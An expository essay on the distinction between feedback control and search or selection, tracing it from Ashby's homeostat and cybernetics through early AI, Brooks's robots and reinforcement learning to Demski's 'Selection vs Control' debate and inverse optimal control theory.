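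Feedback can also have the wrong sign. If someone connects an aeroplane's autopilot to the ailerons the wrong way round, it increases any small roll until the plane crashes. Ross Ashby used this example in *Design for a Brain* (1952) to explain what his homeostat could do that an ordinary controller could not.

Ashby's homeostat had four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet that sent out a current proportional to its distance from the centre. These currents pushed the other magnets. With some settings of the connections, the magnets returned to the centre after a disturbance, and with others they swung away faster and faster. Each unit had a switch with 25 positions, so there were 25^4, or 390,625, combinations. Ashby took the values for these positions from a table of random numbers. If a magnet swung more than about 45 degrees from the centre, its switch moved from one position to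 the next until the magnet came back within the limit.

In one test, Ashby reversed a connection so that a stable unit became unstable. The switch moved once, and the new setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth succeeded. He also tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The homeostat found a stable combination, but became unstable when he removed the fibre.

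The homeostat controls the positions of its magnets and selects the settings that determine how it controls them. Its selection is crude because it keeps the first combination of settings that holds the magnets within the limits, without comparing combinations to see which is better. Ashby said each new trial is "only different" from the last and no better. The homeostat tries new settings while the magnets are moving out of control, so an aeroplane with an autopilot that worked this way would have to survive the bad settings.

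An ordinary linear system with a thousand variables needs at least a thousand correct adjustments to be stable, but Ashby thought that a machine like the homeostat would need only about six specifications. This would make the machine easier to design, but not faster to stabilize. If stability depended on 100 connections, each with an even chance of being right, and all of them had to be right at once, the machine would need about 10^30 trials on average, because a failed trial wouldn't show which connections were already right. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle found in simulation that adding units lengthened the time taken.

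William Powers, who founded perceptual control theory, proposed a similar process for the brain in 1960. The theory attributes behaviour to a hierarchy of feedback loops that keep perceptions close to reference values. To explain how the hierarchy develops, Powers supposed that an inherited system monitors critical variables in the body. When one departs from its reference value, the system makes random changes to connections in the brain until the variable recovers, a process Powers called reorganization.

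Powers realised that purely random changes would be very inefficient, so in *E-coli reorganization principle* (2003) he borrowed the bacterium's method. The strengths of the system's connections drift in a random direction. They keep drifting the same way while the error in the critical variable shrinks, and when it grows, the system picks another direction at random. Powers demonstrated the principle with a computer game in which a dot moves across the screen and the player can only tap a key to send it in a new random direction. He estimated that players reach the target at least half as fast as they would if they could steer straight toward it. Players do better than real bacteria partly because they can abandon a bad direction at once, whereas Berg found that *E. coli* does not cut its bad runs short.

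In reorganization, the system steers the critical variable, such as body temperature, and selects directions in which to change the brain's connections. The directions are random, and only the timing of the changes depends on the error. Each trial starts from wherever the last one ended, so reorganization can keep partial progress, whereas the homeostat jumps to an unrelated setting after each failure.

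This works less well as the number of connections grows. Powers used the method to solve simultaneous equations and found it still fairly fast with 50 variables, though slower than with fewer. *Characterising the learning process in the Vector representation* explains that in a space with very many dimensions, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to the one that leads to the target. With 50 variables, a step in a typical random direction makes about a seventh as much progress as a step straight toward the target, and with a million, about a thousandth. Powers's game shows that well-timed random changes can reach a target, but it is not evidence that brains learn this way.

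## Why AI research split into search and feedback

Ashby and Powers belonged to a tradition that explained purposeful behaviour through feedback. In the mid-1950s another group of researchers began to explain intelligence through search and called their field artificial intelligence. For decades the two groups mostly worked in different university departments and used different vocabularies, although each kept borrowing the other's mechanism.

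### Purpose as negative feedback

Wartime gunnery did much to shape the feedback tradition. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they then wrote a short paper about purpose in general, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943).

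Rosenblueth and colleagues looked only at an object's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure. A clock runs in an orderly way but has no final condition that it works toward. A gun may serve somebody's purpose, but it can also be fired at random. A torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose of its own, because signals from the target correct its course. The researchers defined "teleological" behaviour as behaviour controlled by negative feedback, that is, by the remaining error. An old objection to talk of purpose was that a future goal cannot cause a present action. This definition answered it by making the present error the cause.

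They supported the idea with a medical comparison. A patient with damage to the cerebellum can sit still, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. A machine whose feedback overcorrects fails in the same way. They had more trouble with a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for the snake to correct by sight. They classed the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, but also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback. Presumably the snake gets its signal from the frog before it strikes.

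Wiener named the new field cybernetics, from the Greek for "steersman". A series of conferences sponsored by the Macy Foundation from 1946 to 1953 brought its engineers and physiologists together with social scientists such as Margaret Mead. Warren McCulloch, who chaired the conferences, explained in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* that only the information going round a feedback loop mattered, not the energy, which let the group treat nerves and amplifiers alike.

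Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, thought the 1943 paper had settled whether a machine could have a purpose. But he wrote in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983) that this left the question of intelligence open. Animals plainly have purposes, but their intelligence has strong limits.

### Reasoning as search

Newell's own answer was the Logic Theorist, a program he wrote with his colleague Herbert Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw. In January 1956 Simon told his students, "Over Christmas, Al Newell and I invented a thinking machine." The two had worked out on paper how a computer could prove theorems in logic. The program started from the theorem and worked backwards, looking for statements that implied it. According to *Conjoined Twins*, a history of early AI in Communications of the ACM, it treated reasoning as a tree whose branches were sequences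 of possible operations, and used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to cut off unpromising ones. It eventually proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*.

That summer Newell and Simon took the program to a Dartmouth College workshop that John McCarthy had proposed the year before under the title "artificial intelligence". The workshop produced no great advance, but Mitchell credits it in *Symbols versus Cybernetics* with distinguishing the new field from several related ones.

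Marvin Minsky, another of its organizers, gave the field a theoretical outline in 1961. His paper *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* divided the work into five problems and put search first. A program that can check a proposed solution can in principle solve the problem by trying every possibility, but chess has about 10^120 paths, too many for any foreseeable computer. Minsky introduced three of the other problems as ways to shrink the search. Pattern recognition restricts each method to the cases that suit it, learning uses earlier attempts to direct later ones, and planning replaces the original search with a smaller one. He left induction, the fifth, for more general questions. Since nobody could analyse chess or most of mathematics completely, he thought "some core of search" would always remain.

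In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture*, Newell and Simon (1976) turned this into the general hypothesis that intelligent systems solve problems by generating symbolic structures and modifying them until one is a solution.

### Documented reasons and a legend

In a popular story told in Cyborg Anthropology's *History of the Term AI*, Wiener was notorious for turning up at cybernetics conferences near his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and lecturing everyone at length, so the organizers chose the name "artificial intelligence" to avoid attracting him.

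The story exaggerates something McCarthy did write. In a review of the essay collection *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, he said that one of his reasons for inventing the term "artificial intelligence" was to escape association with cybernetics. He thought its concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he did not want to have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. (Analog devices work with continuously varying quantities such as voltages, whereas digital computers work with discrete symbols.) McCarthy doesn't mention keeping Wiener out of a meeting, and the story omits his technical objection. He also wrote this decades after he coined the term, since the draft in his files is dated June 1989. Elsewhere he gave a different motive. Many of the papers he and Claude Shannon had collected under the modest title *Automata Studies* disappointed him, and he wanted the next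 name to state the aim openly.

The review mentions a second difference, which probably mattered more. McCarthy thought the way to AI was to program computers, whereas Wiener, McCulloch and Ashby thought in terms of building machines. Newell's history also says that AI split from cybernetics over symbolic versus continuous systems, and over whether to study psychology or the nervous system. Newell warned readers that he was a partisan in these disputes, but he and McCarthy agree on this point.

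Institutions then widened the gap. According to Newell, researchers working on continuous systems ended up in electrical engineering departments, while AI researchers ended up in computer science. McCarthy credits much of AI's early funding to J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who ran a new office at the US defence research agency ARPA. Licklider had also taken part in the Macy conferences. According to *The Cybernetics Moment by Ronald R. Kline* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, he ended a heated debate there about the meaning of "digital" by proposing that everyone use the words as best they could.

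The fields did not separate cleanly in 1956. Kline (2011), in *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, used unpublished archives and describes the relations between them in the 1950s as complex. The Dartmouth proposal's topics included networks of artificial neurons, already an established subject in cybernetics. In his paper for *Automata Studies*, Ashby treated intelligence as a power of appropriate selection, a view close to Newell and Simon's. Minsky praised Ashby's discussion of search, though he thought the principle behind the homeostat was little more than searching "until something stops it".

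### Feedback inside the search programs

Newell, Shaw and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver, which they began in 1957, resembled a controller more closely than the Logic Theorist did. It used a method called means-ends analysis. The program compared the present situation with the goal, identified a difference between them, looked up an operation that reduces that kind of difference, and applied it. If it could not yet apply the operation, it set a subgoal of removing whatever prevented it from doing so.

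Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a parent who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is one of distance, which a car can reduce. The car won't start because its battery is flat, but a garage can supply a new one. He has to tell the garage that he needs it, so he telephones. A thermostat also acts on a measured difference, but it responds to only one kind of difference and has only one remedy.

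The General Problem Solver, by contrast, changed only a description of the situation, so if a step led nowhere, it could return to an earlier description and try another operation. This matters in problems where the solution requires temporarily increasing the difference from the goal. In one puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Normally one person rows the boat back, but halfway through the solution two people have to return. A process that only reduced the number still waiting to cross would get stuck there, like the lamp-seeking robot in its dead end.

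In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram made the connection with feedback explicit. They proposed a unit of behaviour called TOTE, for test, operate, test, exit. Someone hammering a nail tests whether the head is flush with the wood, strikes it if it sticks up, and repeats this until it is flush. The striking consists of smaller units of the same form, in which he tests whether the hammer is up or down and then lowers or lifts it. Miller and his colleagues thought that a plan was a hierarchy of such units. A plan in this sense can consist entirely of feedback loops, but the loops do not explain how someone finds a good plan in the first place, which the General Problem Solver was at least an attempt to explain.

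Minsky's paper also contains a feedback device. To get the highest output from a machine whose workings are unknown, he suggested hill-climbing, which means varying each input slightly, measuring the effect, and moving the inputs in the direction that raises the output fastest. In one version, all the inputs jitter at once, and a separate unit for each input slowly shifts it according to how its jitter correlates with the output. Minsky noted that engineers studied such systems as "self-optimizing" servomechanisms (machines governed by feedback). The method scales well because the work of finding the right direction grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. But he doubted that it could solve really hard problems, in which a small change usually makes either no difference or a very large one. Where small changes make no difference, the method has no direction to follow and wanders.

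By the end of the 1960s, the division of AI into separate problems was becoming hard to maintain. MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* acknowledged that its researchers could no longer separate programs cleanly into parts such as tree search, learning and planning, because events at one level required attention at others.

### Brooks's robots

Most robot builders in AI nevertheless designed their robots around planning. The robots used sensors to build an internal model of the world, searched the model for a plan and then carried it out. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, criticised this approach in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). He pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could move about and perceive well, but only a small fraction of that time to get from those animals to human reasoning.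 He inferred that reacting to the world is the hard part, and that reasoning is fairly simple once an animal can do that. He thought explicit models got in the way, at least for simple intelligence, and that a robot did better to use the world as its own model by sensing it again whenever it needed to know something.

His robots were built in layers that each connected sensors directly to action. In a robot called Allen, the lowest layer moved it away from anything its sonar detected nearby. A second layer made it wander in a new direction every ten seconds or so, and a third looked for distant places and headed for them, while the lowest layer kept avoiding obstacles. Herbert, a later robot, collected empty drink cans from desks. The part that found a can steered the robot up to it but sent no message to the arm. The arm started moving when it detected that the wheels had stopped, and the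 hand closed when something interrupted a beam between its fingers.

These machines were good evidence that robots can do useful things in a cluttered office without comparing plans. The evolutionary argument is weaker, because the time evolution took to produce an ability depends on much besides its difficulty. David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, replied in the same volume of the journal as Brooks's paper. He accepted that much activity needs no internal model, but listed tasks that seem to need one, such as taking precautions against a future danger, predicting what other people will do, and working out how to rearrange a refrigerator to fit in a new pot. In each case the robot has to respond to something its sensors cannot yet detect. Brooks's own laboratory soon moved some way in this direction with Toto, a robot built by Maja Matarić that stored landmarks as a network and found routes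 by spreading a signal through it from the destination.

### Two roots of reinforcement learning

Researchers on learning reunited the traditions most successfully. Sutton and Barto trace reinforcement learning to two main roots that developed largely independently. One is learning by trial and error, which began with the psychology of animal learning and runs through some of the earliest work in AI. The other is optimal control, which mostly involved no learning. Lanham (2020), in *Hands-On Reinforcement Learning for Games*, identifies the third, later strand that joined them as temporal-difference learning, in which a system uses a later prediction to correct an earlier one.

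Optimal control differs from what a thermostat does. Sutton, Barto and Williams, in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, distinguish keeping a system on a reference trajectory from making some measure of its behaviour as large or small as possible, with no reference to follow. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman found a way to solve such problems, which he called dynamic programming. Its central idea is an equation for the value of a state:

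value of a state = the best, over all actions, of (immediate reward + value of the next state)

Suppose a driver in town A can reach B in three hours or C in one. The quickest way on to the destination takes two hours from B and six from C. The journey takes 3 + 2 = 5 hours through B and 1 + 6 = 7 through C, so the driver should go through B, even though the first stage is longer. Dynamic programming finds the quickest route by working backwards from the destination, without listing every complete route. But it requires all the roads and travel times beforehand.

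Reinforcement learning replaces that knowledge with experience. Christopher Watkins recalls in *Turing Award 2025* how he arrived at Q-learning, which he called the simplest method of all, and submitted it in his doctoral thesis in May 1989. The learner keeps an estimate for each action in each state and corrects it after every trial. For travel times, the rule is

new estimate = old estimate + α × (time taken + best estimate from the next town − old estimate)

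where α is a number between 0 and 1. If the driver had expected seven hours through B, and reaches B in three with an estimated two to go, the error is 3 + 2 − 7 = −2. With α = 0.5, the estimate falls to six hours. The correction is a fraction of an error, as in the shower, but the driver also has to compare roads and must sometimes try one that looks worse, since the estimate for it may be wrong.

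### What each side left in the vocabulary

Reinforcement learning also gave the word "feedback" a second meaning. A thermostat's feedback is an error that shows whether the room needs more heat or less. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Sutton said that the feedback in reinforcement learning is evaluative, meaning that a reward or penalty indicates how good an action was but not what the right action would have been. The learner has to find the right action by trying others, so feedback in this sense drives a kind of selection.

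Terms such as "goal", "solution" and "search space" carry over the search tradition's assumption that a programmer can write down a goal separately from what the program does. This follows from Minsky's usual assumption that a problem comes with a systematic way to decide whether a proposed solution is acceptable. Hubinger and colleagues make the same separation when they require an optimizer to contain an explicit representation of its objective. Cybernetics did not require this. Rosenblueth and colleagues treated a goal as a final state toward which an observer could interpret behaviour as directed, and Demski's proposed measure of "control power" follows this older approach.

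Reinforcement learning took its externally supplied objective from optimal control, and renamed the engineer's controller an "agent" and the system it controls an "environment". The mathematics doesn't require deliberation, though the word "agent" suggests it. Bellman's word "policy" is more neutral because it leaves open how the system arrives at its next action, so it covers both a thermostat's two-line rule and a chess program's search through millions of positions.

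## Where the line between selection and control falls

The word "policy" does not separate control from selection. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski tried several features that might, but he thought each one misclassified at least one borderline case.

### How good the evaluations are

The route planner calculates the exact length of every route it tries, while the missile's full result comes too late for it to use. The difference might therefore be that selection is optimization with perfect feedback and control is optimization with poor feedback.

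Considering the resources needed to evaluate options makes this idea attractive. *Control vs Selection* (2024) describes a hypothetical device that can teleport its owner to any point in space and back. Someone looking for a heat source could visit a thousand places, return home and pick the hottest. If each trip took so many resources that the owner could make only one, they would have to use the clues they had to aim it well. Demski agrees that a search turns into pure control as the resources needed to evaluate an option go to infinity. At the other extreme, evaluation takes so few resources that the process can check every option and output the best.

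The quality of feedback doesn't reliably distinguish selection from control. Stochastic gradient descent gets only a noisy estimate of the error at each step, from a small random sample of the data. A chess program can't evaluate a move exactly either, because it would have to play out everything that might follow. Demski considers both to be clearly selection, although others dispute this for gradient descent. But a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller, and unlimited evaluations would hardly help it. One reader of Demski's essay pointed out that no pattern of switching will heat a cold hot tub better than leaving the heater on until the water is warm enough.

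### Whether earlier choices change later ones

A program searching for a short delivery route doesn't change any route's length by trying others first, but each turn a missile makes changes which paths it can still take. Demski therefore considered whether selection requires options that stay the same while the search runs.

Demski doesn't count simulated annealing as an exception to this rule, even though it only tries small changes to its current route. All the other routes are still available, and the program just limits which ones it considers next.

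The multi-armed bandit is harder to classify. In this problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines without knowing how often each pays out. Pulling a lever does not alter any machine, so the options are as fixed as the delivery routes. Demski still calls it a control problem, because the gambler actually wins or loses money on every pull.

Suppose one slot machine pays a dollar on 60% of pulls and another on 40%. An inspector who only has to identify the better machine, and doesn't play with her own money, can pull each lever 500 times and will almost certainly be right. A gambler who used his 1,000 pulls this way would win about $500, $100 less than he would expect from playing only the better machine. He should instead pull each lever about 50 times and then stay with the machine that has paid more. He will settle on the wrong machine about one time in fifty, but his expected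 loss, including the cost of the trial pulls, falls to about $14.

The inspector and the gambler face the same machines and differ only in how their success is measured. The inspector is judged by her final verdict, and the gambler by the total payout from all his pulls. If the inspector had to pay for each pull, her problem would become more like his as the price rose.

### Whether only the end result matters

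Computer scientists make a similar distinction between offline and online algorithms. An offline algorithm can work on a problem for a long time before it gives a result, while an online algorithm has to act as events unfold, and each of its outputs matters. Engineers can let a neural network perform badly for millions of training steps in a lab, but they would hesitate to train it on a live website, where visitors would get the bad outputs. Online algorithms also have to handle conditions that change while they run.

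Demski thought this was the best definition he had tried. It also made him less surprised when methods that test many settings beat reinforcement learning on some problems. Researchers developed reinforcement learning with an online learner in mind, but they often use it offline to produce a good agent, and then the agent's performance during training hardly matters.

Demski's counterexample is natural selection. It runs online, since real organisms live and die in a changing environment, but he regards it as obviously a selection process. A commenter on the essay disagreed and wondered why anyone would consider it an obvious example. The commenter argued that it shares only one feature with Demski's prototype of selection, direct feedback on each variant. Natural selection can only modify organisms that already exist, a variant's success depends on what else has evolved, and there is no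 final output that the rest of the process served to produce.

Campbell's account gives a reason to count natural selection as a selection process, since it meets his three conditions of variation, testing and retention. If these conditions are enough, it does not matter whether the trials use many resources or the environment changes.

This criterion also has a difficult case, the modern nitrogen cycle. The cycle has persisted for about 2.7 billion years, although the species that carry it out have changed a great deal. It seems not to have competed against other nitrogen cycles, and *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) asks what it could mean to select from a set of one. Ashby's homeostat also had only one body, but it tried another setting whenever one failed. If some change had ended the nitrogen cycle, nothing would have guaranteed a second attempt. Persistence alone therefore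 looks too weak to count as selection, unless successive versions of the cycle can serve as the candidates.

### Two kinds of object or two kinds of analysis

Finally, Demski suggested that selection and control may not be different kinds of object. Calling something a selection process describes a good deal of how it works inside, by trying options and evaluating them, while calling something a control process mainly describes what it achieves, however it works inside.

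People can look at the same system from outside or from inside. Researchers who test a trained network on new data look at training from outside, as though it had one chance to produce a good network. Decision theorists look at a controller from inside and describe its beliefs, goals and options, even if they have to invent these parts. Both views are useful for a chess program.

One of Hubinger's co-authors endorsed this suggestion in the comments and compared it to their group's distinction between a mesa-objective, which a trained model represents and uses to guide its search, and a behavioural objective, which the model appears to pursue based on its behaviour. The co-author would have preferred a distinction based only on behaviour, since behaviour causes the damage, but the group had not found one.

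A later reviewer of the essay thought the difference was more fundamental, with selection and control having different "type signatures", a programmer's term for what a function takes and returns. In the reviewer's account, a selection process optimizes the values of variables in a model, which may not correspond to anything real. A controller such as a thermostat acts directly on its environment and may contain no model of what the temperature will be in a few minutes.

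The idea of two analyses only partly explains why the chess program fits both descriptions. The inside view is literally true of the chess program, because its code contains a set of options and compares them. Anyone can also describe a thermostat as choosing the best heater setting, but that is a figure of speech, because the thermostat has no set of options and makes no comparison.

### Inner search and outward behaviour

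In a review of *Selection vs Control*, the AI safety researcher Adam Shimi kept Demski's contrast between inside and outside but did not use the concept of control. He distinguished internal optimization, which is search, from external optimization, which he described using Alex Flint's idea of an optimizing system. Such a system reliably moves from a wide range of starting states to a small set of target states. A thermostat optimizes only externally. Shimi thought that everything that optimizes internally also optimizes externally.

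Another commenter objected that a planner with a false world model can search well and still achieve nothing in its surroundings. Shimi answered that the search at least pushes the computer's own memory toward states that contain a good answer. This defends his claim only by counting the computer's memory as part of the system being optimized, so external optimization no longer implies any success outside the computer.

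The commenter also pointed out that some optimizers do not work step by step. To find where x² − 6x + 10 is lowest, a program can set the slope, 2x − 6, to zero and calculate that x = 3, without a first guess to improve on. Shimi replied that the computer still passes through a series of states, but the commenter doubted that the target states have to be a subset of the starting states, as Flint's definition requires.

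### Maps and territories

In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021), John Wentworth, who also works on AI alignment, classified optimization by whether the options are things in a model or things in the world. In his terms, route-planning software searches a map, while thermostats, missiles and water flowing downhill search the territory.

In his example, someone searches a pile of rocks for the heaviest one that does not outweigh a reference weight. With a balance, they can take each rock in turn, throw it away if it is heavier than the reference, and otherwise keep it if it is heavier than the best so far. Or they can weigh every rock on a scale, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and run the same comparisons there. The algorithm is the same, but the second version compares recorded numbers instead of the rocks themselves.

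A map takes work to make, but people can make it before they know what they will need it for, and use it many times. Once 1,000 rocks are sorted by weight, it takes about ten comparisons to find the right one for any new reference weight. But a map can be wrong, because the scale may drift or someone may lose track of which rock a number belongs to. It may also leave out what matters, as a table of weights does if the next task is to find the most beautiful rock. David Manheim had described the same trade-off for rocket design in *What does Optimization Mean, Again?* (2019). Designers use a simplified model instead of building and launching every candidate, and errors in the model can lead them to a bad rocket.

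Comparing rocks on a balance, Wentworth's own example, is selection because it means trying candidates and keeping the best, but it takes place in the territory. Evolution and the teleporter also select in the territory. Whether a process is selection therefore does not determine whether it takes place in the map or the territory, which suggests that Wentworth was wrong to think his distinction usually underlies Demski's.

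Some readers also doubted that the boundary between map and territory is sharp, since a spreadsheet is a physical thing too. Rocks laid out in order of weight are still rocks, but they also serve as an index. A person looking for a place in a park may use both map and territory, alternating between checking a phone and looking around.

### Where the behaviour came from

In *Optimisation*, Raymond Douglas distinguishes selective from predictive optimization partly by a system's history. Bacteria that develop resistance to an antibiotic are selective, whereas a hacker who works out how to enter a secure system is predictive. Douglas accepts that the two often mix and that all predictive optimizers ultimately came from selective ones.

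Douglas uses the word "selective" differently from Demski. By Demski's account, a program that searches the possible moves in Connect Four is a standard selection process, but Douglas classes it as predictive because it uses predictions of what follows from each move. One commenter therefore asked whether prediction might itself be selection among hypotheses.

Douglas's scheme is meant to prevent mistaken expectations. A system that predicts can find new ways to reach its goal when circumstances change, as long as its world model still applies. Selected behaviour tends to fail in unfamiliar circumstances, and it can serve an outcome nobody intended. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it fails for the thermostat, which counts as predictive yet cannot make a new prediction when someone moves it next to an oven.

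### Loops inside loops

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, applied Demski's distinction to human goals in *On Goal-Models* (2026). He thinks control best describes people who are near their goal, such as a chief executive who keeps a company on a stable course. A school student who wants to become a chief executive is too far from that goal to steer toward it and first has to select a plan. Similarly, a dancer steers while performing but had to choose the piece beforehand, and the style and career before that. In these examples, selection looks like an outer loop and control like an inner one.

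Ngo then questions this picture, because the criteria for such choices have to come from somewhere. He suggests that people try to maintain an identity, such as "I'm successful", and choose goals that fit it, which would make the outermost loop a control process. When a commenter asked where identities come from, someone replied that they fit earlier identities and ultimately go back to what the brain has rewarded. If reward selects behaviour, as Skinner thought, there is a selection process outside Ngo's control loop. Whether the outermost loop is selection or control seems to depend on how far back one traces the origins of a goal. Ngo calls his broader theory "fairly inchoate".

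Another commenter proposed a single axis, the size of the gap that a world model has to bridge between evaluating an option and using it. If a dancer learns six dances and performs them for her coach before choosing one for a competition, the gap is small, because she only has to predict how the judges' taste differs from the coach's. If she chooses a dance before learning it, she also has to predict her own skill, which the commenter considers closer to control. The axis works well for choices made in advance but is less helpful for a thermostat, which has no world model.

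### One dance under every scheme

Suppose the dancer can choose her dance in either of these ways. She then performs it at the competition and corrects her balance and timing as she goes. The table applies each scheme to both ways of choosing and to the performance.

| Distinction | Imagining six dances and picking one | Learning six and letting the coach pick | Performing the dance |
|---|---|---|---|
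| Selection or control (Demski) | Selection in her head, within a control process | Selection, with costly trials | Control |
| Internal or external optimization (Shimi) | Internal search | Search, if dancer and coach count as one system | External |
| Map or territory (Wentworth) | Map | Territory | Territory |
| Selective or predictive (Douglas) | Predictive | Mostly selective | Mixed |
| Outer or inner loop (Ngo) | Outer loop, selection | Outer loop, selection | Inner loop, control |
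| Size of the gap (commenter) | Large, so closer to control | Small, so closer to selection | Unclear |

The main disagreement is over a dancer who chooses which dance to learn by imagining each one. Ngo calls this selection because the dancer compares several options. The commenter calls it control because she will learn only one and can't go back to see how the others would have turned out. Both descriptions are accurate, since the first applies to the comparison she imagines and the second to the consequences of her choice.

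The schemes split differently over the coach's choice. Wentworth groups it with the performance because both involve real dancing, while Demski's prototypes put the two on opposite sides of the line. The performance is hard to classify under Douglas's scheme, because the dancer has kept the movements that worked in practice, which makes them selective, but she also anticipates where her weight will be a moment later.

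### What is a matter of degree

Most of these criteria vary continuously. Evaluations vary in accuracy and in the resources they require. Earlier choices can affect later ones slightly or decisively, and the loss from a trial can range from a cent to a life. A system can rely on a map for part of a task and on its senses for the rest, and the gap between a test and real use can be any size.

Processes that compare candidates differ in kind from those that don't. They evaluate at least two candidates, and the results determine which they keep. Whether a system does this can still depend on which part of it one examines and for how long. Over a few seconds, *E. coli* compares two readings taken along a single path. Over several minutes, it tries many directions and spends longer on the good ones, which looks more like selection, though it never goes back to the best one.

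Control depends instead on how much the consequences of each step matter. This varies by degree and depends on what an observer counts as success, as the inspector and the gambler show. The two criteria are separate, so a process can meet both, either or neither. The route planner compares candidates, but only its final answer has to be right. The thermostat steers a real room without comparing anything, and the chess program compares moves in order to steer a real game. The program that solves 2x − 6 = 0 neither compares candidates nor steers anything.

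## Whether control reduces to search, or search to control

Comparing candidates and steering a course of events are different activities, but one might still reduce to the other. A controller could be the result of a search that someone completed in advance, and a search algorithm could be a feedback loop that adjusts a guess the way a thermostat adjusts the temperature of a room. Each description is exact in some cases, but either can be applied so loosely that it fits every case.

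### A search that ends in a formula

Take the shower again, without the delay. The water is x degrees too hot, and at each step the person turns the tap to change its temperature by u degrees:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)

Suppose each step carries a penalty of x² + u², where x is the error and u is the adjustment, and the aim is to minimize the total penalty over all future steps. Engineers call a problem with linear dynamics and quadratic penalties a linear-quadratic regulator.

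Bellman's equation solves this problem as it solved the driver's. Doubling the starting error would double every later error and adjustment, and so quadruple the total cost. The lowest total cost from x is therefore Px², where P is a number still to be worked out:

Px² = the minimum over u of x² + u² + P(x + u)²

The right-hand side is lowest where its slope, 2u + 2P(x + u), is zero, which gives u = −Px/(1 + P). Substituting this and dividing by x² gives P = 1 + P/(1 + P), or

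P² = P + 1

This is a simple case of the Riccati equation. Its positive solution is P = 1.618, so the best rule is u = −0.618x. Under this rule, an error of 10 degrees shrinks to 3.8 after one step and 1.5 after two.

The rule multiplies the error by a fixed number, and *LQR through the Lens of First Order Methods* (2019) points out that this form is derived by dynamic programming rather than assumed. The solution also covers every starting temperature, because *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that the value function describes the lowest cost from every possible state, not only along one trajectory. With many variables, P becomes a matrix, and *Beyond Test-Time Memory* (2026) derives the rule for that case by the same backward reasoning.

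A program without the formula could search for the action instead. At x = 10, it would score each candidate by u² + 1.618(10 + u)², leaving out the term for the current error, which is the same for every action. Doing nothing scores 161.8, an adjustment of −5 scores 65.5, and one of −7 scores 63.6. The lowest score, 61.8, comes from an adjustment of −6.18, which is the same adjustment the formula gives.

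The controller only multiplies. People did the minimization once, on paper, to derive the formula it uses. This is an example of amortized computation, work done once during design or training so that good answers can later be produced without searching. The derivation didn't involve comparing candidates either, because calculus gives the minimum directly. Calling the rule an implicit search means that it gives the same answers as a particular search and that people derived it from the same objective.

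That objective may not be what the designers wanted. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, quote two engineers who admitted to changing the weights in the cost until the resulting controller looked good. The engineers said their real criterion was the judgement they used in doing so. The formula then minimizes the written cost exactly, but that cost is partly a means of adjusting the controller.

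### Which controllers are optimal for some cost

In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) reversed the problem by starting with a controller and looking for all the objective functions that would make it optimal.

For the shower, the answer follows from a general test in *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (Palan, McCauley and colleagues, 2020). A rule u = −kx, with k between 0 and 1, is optimal if adjustments count (1 − k)/k² times as much as errors, which is twice as much for k = 0.5. A rule with k = 1.5 also brings the water to the right temperature, but it fails the test for all weights. Its errors are as large as with k = 0.5, but it takes three times as much turning, so it can't be the best choice if turning counts at all.

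Kalman's own theorem concerns linear controllers that act continuously on a single control variable, can measure the whole state, and have a quadratic cost function. A stable controller of this kind is optimal if and only if its return difference has an absolute value of at least one at all frequencies. The return difference is 1 + G, as in the heater example, except that the loop gain G now depends on frequency. Feedback divides the effect of a disturbance by this quantity, so an optimal controller never increases that effect at any frequency.

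Many stable controllers fail this condition. Suppose a controller pushes a one-kilogram cart toward a mark on a frictionless track with a force equal to a times its distance from the mark, and brakes it with a force equal to b times its speed. The cart comes to rest at the mark for any positive a and b, but the condition holds only if b² is at least 2a. With weaker braking, the cart overshoots too much for the controller to be optimal under any cost function that Kalman allowed. The condition takes a different form for controllers that act in steps, like the person in the shower. *Inverse optimal control problem for linear discrete-time systems* gives a criterion for such controllers and discusses the differences.

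The answer depends on which costs are allowed. Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality*, also allow costs that contain the product of x and u, and prove that every stabilizing linear controller is optimal for some such cost that is positive whenever x or u is nonzero. For example, the overcorrecting rule u = −1.5x is optimal for the cost 27x² + 20xu + 4u². But for a given x, the cost of a single step is lowest at u = −2.5x, so the preference for overshooting is built into the cost.

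The claim becomes empty if any loss function is allowed. Any policy, linear or not, minimizes the squared difference between the action taken and the action the policy prescribes, because that difference is zero whenever the policy is followed. Hubinger and colleagues' objective for the brick works in the same way. Obermayer and Muckler note that even an unstable system can count as optimal if one may choose any loss function. For example, a person who turned the tap the wrong way and doubled the error at every step would be optimal in this sense.

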